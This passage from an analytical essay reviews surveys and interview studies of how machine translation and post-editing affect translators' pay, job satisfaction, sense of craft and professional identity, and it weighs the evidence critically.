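Penet and colleagues also sorted the written comments by seven aspects of job quality, using a framework from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. Only comments about working time were positive on balance. Eighty percent of those about earnings and 70 percent of those about prospects were negative. Comments about skills and discretion, the category closest to deskilling, were 49 percent negative and 45 percent positive.

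The comments are gloomier than the answers to the fixed questions, probably because people with a complaint have more reason to write one. The researchers also chose the framework after the survey, so some of the seven aspects have few comments. But the comments show what people blamed. When 71 respondents explained why they were unhappy with their income, 33 mentioned falling demand and 15 mentioned agencies' practices. Only five comments on income explicitly mentioned technology. Respondents' complaints about low pay may therefore be largely separate from their complaints about how work is organised.

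Respondents mentioned post-editing more often as a fear about the future. All 18 comments about how translators' skills and discretion would change were negative, and most of these respondents expected post-editing to take over. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and some of what they feared has probably happened since.

*The Good Life?*, by the same three researchers, draws on 209 of these freelancers, so its survey results do not independently confirm the first article. It adds three focus groups from December 2023, with 28 participants in all, and examines status more closely. Eighty percent of the freelancers thought translators played an important role in society, while 77 percent believed the public considered them unimportant or only slightly important. The study did not survey the public itself. Finnish researchers had found a similar gap in 2018, so post-editing seems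 unlikely to be the main cause.

Some participants drew their professional self-worth from other translators, who understood what they did. Others felt that direct clients respected them but agencies did not. One of them found this "ironic", since agencies should know what translation involves. Another participant was impatient with the subject and said that respect was "the last thing on their minds" for translators struggling to pay their bills.

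Post-editing threatened people's pride more directly. One participant said the growing amount of proofreading and post-editing "kind of grinds you down". This complaint is about what the translator contributes, so higher pay might not resolve it.

### Insecure about the job, confident in the skill

In *Psychological consequences of the digital transformation of the translation industry*, Christensen, Bundgaard and Flanagan (2024) studied "technostress", the strain people feel when they use or have to adapt to new technology. They invited all 212 members of Denmark's association of certified translators and interpreters to take a survey in October 2023. Eighty-two answered at least some of the questions, and 95 percent of the respondents were self-employed.

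Forty-two percent agreed that technology made them fear losing their jobs. Only 12 percent said it made them insecure about their performance, and 73 percent disagreed. More than a third said technology forced them to work faster or more often, and a similar share felt obliged to be available outside normal hours.

The gap between 42 and 12 percent is the most interesting result for professional identity. In 2023, most of these Danish translators seemed to think that the market for their skill was in danger, even though the skill itself was intact. A translator can be sure of noticing the missing "at least" in the pump instruction and still doubt that anyone will pay them to look for it.

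Christensen and colleagues also expected less experienced translators and those who used the technology to feel less insecure. The averages fit these expectations, but most of the differences were tiny. On a five-point scale, fear of losing one's job averaged 3.13 among the more experienced and 3.06 among the less experienced. Only 63 people answered all the relevant questions, and the researchers found no statistically significant relationship. They describe their expectations as supported, but it would be safer to call them untested.

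One of the larger differences was in insecurity about performance, where translators who never used MT built into translation software scored 2.39 and those who used it scored 1.81. Seeing the tool make mistakes may reassure translators, or confident translators may be more willing to try it. Christensen and colleagues also cite a study by Sakamoto and others in which translators who post-edited more often had a more positive view of MT. Translators may get used to post-editing, or those who hate it may turn it down.

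These results may no longer describe how translators feel. Ninety-four percent of the respondents had never used generative AI for translation, and the best systems have since become about as accurate as an ordinary human translator. Translators who felt confident because machines made mistakes will have found it harder to stay confident.

### Translation as a craft

Daniel Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*. The interviewees worked with 11 languages, on texts including novels, medical documents and app interfaces.

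The researchers use "craft" to mean skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down as rules. Many interviewees said they read a text through before translating it, to get a sense of its terms, tone and purpose. They then had to decide what mattered most. A literary translator described being "the servant of two masters", having to preserve the author's style while producing something English readers would accept. A translator of app interfaces explained that a playful brand might use wordplay in English but friendly sentence endings or emojis in Korean. Another translator had to improvise a Chinese description of a Hot Pocket, an American microwave snack.

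Several of the translators who described translation as a craft also used language models, though more often to look things up than to produce whole translations. One asked a model to shorten text so that it would fit on a screen. A legal translator thought AI could produce a draft but said that, as with something boiling on a stove, "you can't turn your back to it."

Chechelnitsky and colleagues argue that post-editing reduces this kind of work to digital piecework, which they compare to "sewing an individual seam rather than constructing a garment". The comparison is their own, and they support it partly with Moorkens's article and an industry survey. It fits the job of someone who receives only the 300 segments of a manual that software has marked as doubtful. A freelancer who post-edits the whole pump manual is more like a tailor altering a ready-made suit, who has to see how the whole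 suit hangs and is responsible for the fit, although someone else has chosen the cloth and the cut.

The way translation work is organised can hide good craftsmanship even when a person does all the translating. In one interview, an in-house translator said that their company sent work to agencies without knowing which freelancers would do it. Some of the translations were excellent, but the company could not ask for the same person again. It had come to see language models as an improvement because "at least with the LLM, it's consistent". A freelancer in this arrangement could do superb work and get neither praise nor repeat business for it, and so would lack one of Herzberg's main motivators.

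The 19 interviewees came partly from the first author's network and, as the researchers acknowledge, were mostly close to academia. None listed technical translation as their field. People who describe their work as a craft may also be more willing to give a 45-minute interview about it. The interviews show what translators value, but not how many freelancers still have work that lets them put those values into practice.

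### Is post-editing alienated work?

Critics who speak of alienation usually mean more than boredom. Marx argued that workers under capitalism become separated from what they make, from the activity of making it, from their own creative capacities and from other people. All four have some application to translation:

- The agency or client generally owns the translation, and the translator may never see the finished page.
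- Other people may choose the software, the draft and the deadline.
- Correcting a draft may leave little room for invention. Baumgarten and Bourgadel call post-editing "non-creative yet laborious".
- Platforms can make translators race each other for segments.

The last point fits platform work better than freelancing in general. Participants in the British focus groups mostly described other translators as trusted colleagues who gave each other advice and passed on work. The third point depends on the job, since a good translation of a pump manual may need little invention with or without a machine.

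Alienation in Marx's sense describes a worker's situation, so a cheerful worker can be alienated. The translation scholars Cornelia Zwischenberger and Alexa Alfer make a related argument, that translators' satisfaction may partly be a story they tell about themselves. In their view, translators dwell on the rewards of the work and so hide from themselves how little they gain from it financially. Penet and colleagues take up this idea and ask whether love of translation has "masked" problems that are now driving people out.

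Some translators seem to accept this exchange. Three respondents to the British survey said they were content with their income because enjoying the work mattered more. But the argument is hard to test if unhappy translators count as evidence of alienation and happy ones as evidence of masking. A testable version would predict that the translators who enjoy their work most accept the worst terms. The British results give this little support, since fulfilment was highest among those who worked only for direct clients, who generally pay more than agencies.

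The economist David Spencer argues that work is meaningful if it meets people's needs for freedom and creativity as well as for income. He suggests that researchers can judge this partly from the characteristics of the job, including how much variety and discretion it allows, instead of relying on how people feel. By that standard, the British evidence is mixed. Freelancers valued the variety and creativity of their work, but 40 percent said they had little or no control over their working conditions.

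### Why so many translators still like their work

In 2023, 69 percent of British freelancers found translation fulfilling, which suggests that digital Taylorism has not made the work meaningless. Majorities of Belgian and Swiss freelancers were also satisfied with their careers. Penet and colleagues call the combination of fulfilling work and poor conditions the "motivation-satisfaction paradox".

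Herzberg's theory makes this less of a paradox, because poor pay and interesting work affect people in different ways. But the theory does not explain why the work itself remained fulfilling while, according to the critics, companies were making it worse. There are several possible reasons.

The unhappiest translators may already have left the profession. If many did, their departure could explain much of the result, but probably not all of it. If only half of all translators had found their work fulfilling, and only the others left, 28 out of every 100 translators would have had to leave to raise the share to 69 percent. Nobody knows how many left, and Penet and colleagues call for research on the question. If departures were the main explanation, fulfilment should also rise with experience. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.56 among those with less than ten years in the profession, 3.81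 among those with 11 to 20 years and 3.67 among those with more. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Freelancers may also value their independence enough to put up with a lot. The British respondents ranked control over their own schedule first among ten professional priorities, and almost three-quarters of the comments about working time were positive. This independence helps explain why people stay and why more than half were satisfied with their working conditions. It explains less clearly why they find the translation itself fulfilling, although people may enjoy a task more when they have chosen to accept it.

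Some translators have other income, so they can treat low pay as secondary and more easily refuse dull or badly paid work. Forty-one percent of the British respondents worked part-time, occasionally or alongside another job, and several who were content with their earnings mentioned a pension or a partner's income.

Another possibility is that many translators do work that the changes have hardly touched. Post-editing averaged less than a quarter of translators' work in Sakamoto and colleagues' British survey, so the rest could still provide most of the enjoyment. In *The Good Life?*, fulfilment on a five-point scale averaged 4.06 among the 18 freelancers who worked only for direct clients and 3.23 among the 53 who worked only for agencies. The difference is large, but 18 people are a small group, and enthusiastic translators may be better at finding direct clients.

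The agency translators' average of 3.23 is still slightly above the midpoint. If most agency work consisted of translating fragments of text under monitoring, one would expect a lower score. The simplest reading is that critics are describing a real kind of job but exaggerate how many translators had it in 2023. Working conditions had deteriorated according to 72 percent of the respondents, but many could still have been doing work they liked, on worse terms and with less of it available.

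These explanations can all be partly true, but the difference between agencies and direct clients seems the most informative. It suggests that enjoyment depends on who buys the translation and how they treat the translator, and that much of the problem doesn't show up in an average for the whole profession.

### Lost, changed or divided?

For some translators, losing the work would mean losing an identity. One focus group participant, who expected to work for another 30 years, asked, "If I am not a translator, what am I". Translators who keep all their clients but move to post-editing could ask the same question if they think of it as a different occupation.

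Companies increasingly expect translators to change. Rivas Ginel, Hackenbuchner and colleagues (2026), in *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry*, analysed interviews from spring 2024 with 11 translators and interpreters, ten managers and eight academics. They labelled each passage that concerned adaptability, human value, efficiency or the value of technology. Adaptability accounted for 48 percent of the labels and human value for 26 percent. Managers mentioned adaptability and efficiency more often than the others did. "Adapt" most often followed phrases such as "need to" and "have to".

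The figure of 48 percent is weak evidence of how much employers care about adaptability. The interviews were part of a project on digital skills and asked about changes in translators' competences, so adaptability was bound to come up often. The researchers also counted common words such as "skills", "learn" and "change" as possible signs of it, and two people labelling the same material agreed less than researchers normally require. But the managers' emphasis on adaptability fits the rest of the evidence. A company that wants adaptable translators is asking them to treat their present skills as temporary, which is difficult for someone who took 20 years to acquire them.

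Rivas Ginel and colleagues see adaptability more favourably, as a way for translators to influence how companies use technology. Translators who help an agency choose an MT system or decide which texts are safe to automate can realistically have that influence. A freelancer who receives a pre-translated file with fixed settings is less likely to have it, and may be able to adapt only by working faster.

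In interviews from 2022, translators still described themselves in traditional terms, with technology in the background. The findings of a later study differ, which could be because ChatGPT had arrived or because the study included managers and academics. The change may be in how translators see themselves or in what other people expect of them.

The interviews about craft suggest that the profession is divided. Chechelnitsky and colleagues sort their 19 participants into three groups. Seven "traditionals" preferred dictionaries and their own knowledge, and tended to work directly with clients. Eight "operationalists" usually worked in teams or for companies, often with prescribed software. Four "free agents" worked independently and chose their own tools.

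These groups correspond poorly to literary, specialist and agency translators. The traditionals include legal as well as literary translators, and one of the free agents translates literary and religious texts. Control over the work seems to separate people better than the kind of text does. Two translators with long careers, one literary and one legal, could refuse jobs that did not meet their standards, while a medical translator with an in-house job felt pressure from their employer to use AI and work faster. All three saw translation as skilled work that needed human judgement, but the medical translator had less freedom to act on that belief.

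Specialists who deal directly with clients can keep much of their old professional identity, and some agency translators can build a new one around choosing, directing and checking machines. Experienced generalists whose agencies now send them mainly post-editing are the most likely to lose theirs. Sakamoto's theory fits this group best, because they formed their expectations in a different market.

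A student who has always worked with MT may have no earlier professional identity to lose, and could regard checking a draft as an ordinary part of translation. Sakamoto suggests that universities should think about which role they are preparing students for. Several of Chechelnitsky's interviewees argued that beginners should avoid MT and language models until they have developed their own judgement. A translator who starts with post-editing might feel less resentment than an older colleague but, if the interviewees are right, also be less able to tell when the machine is wrong.
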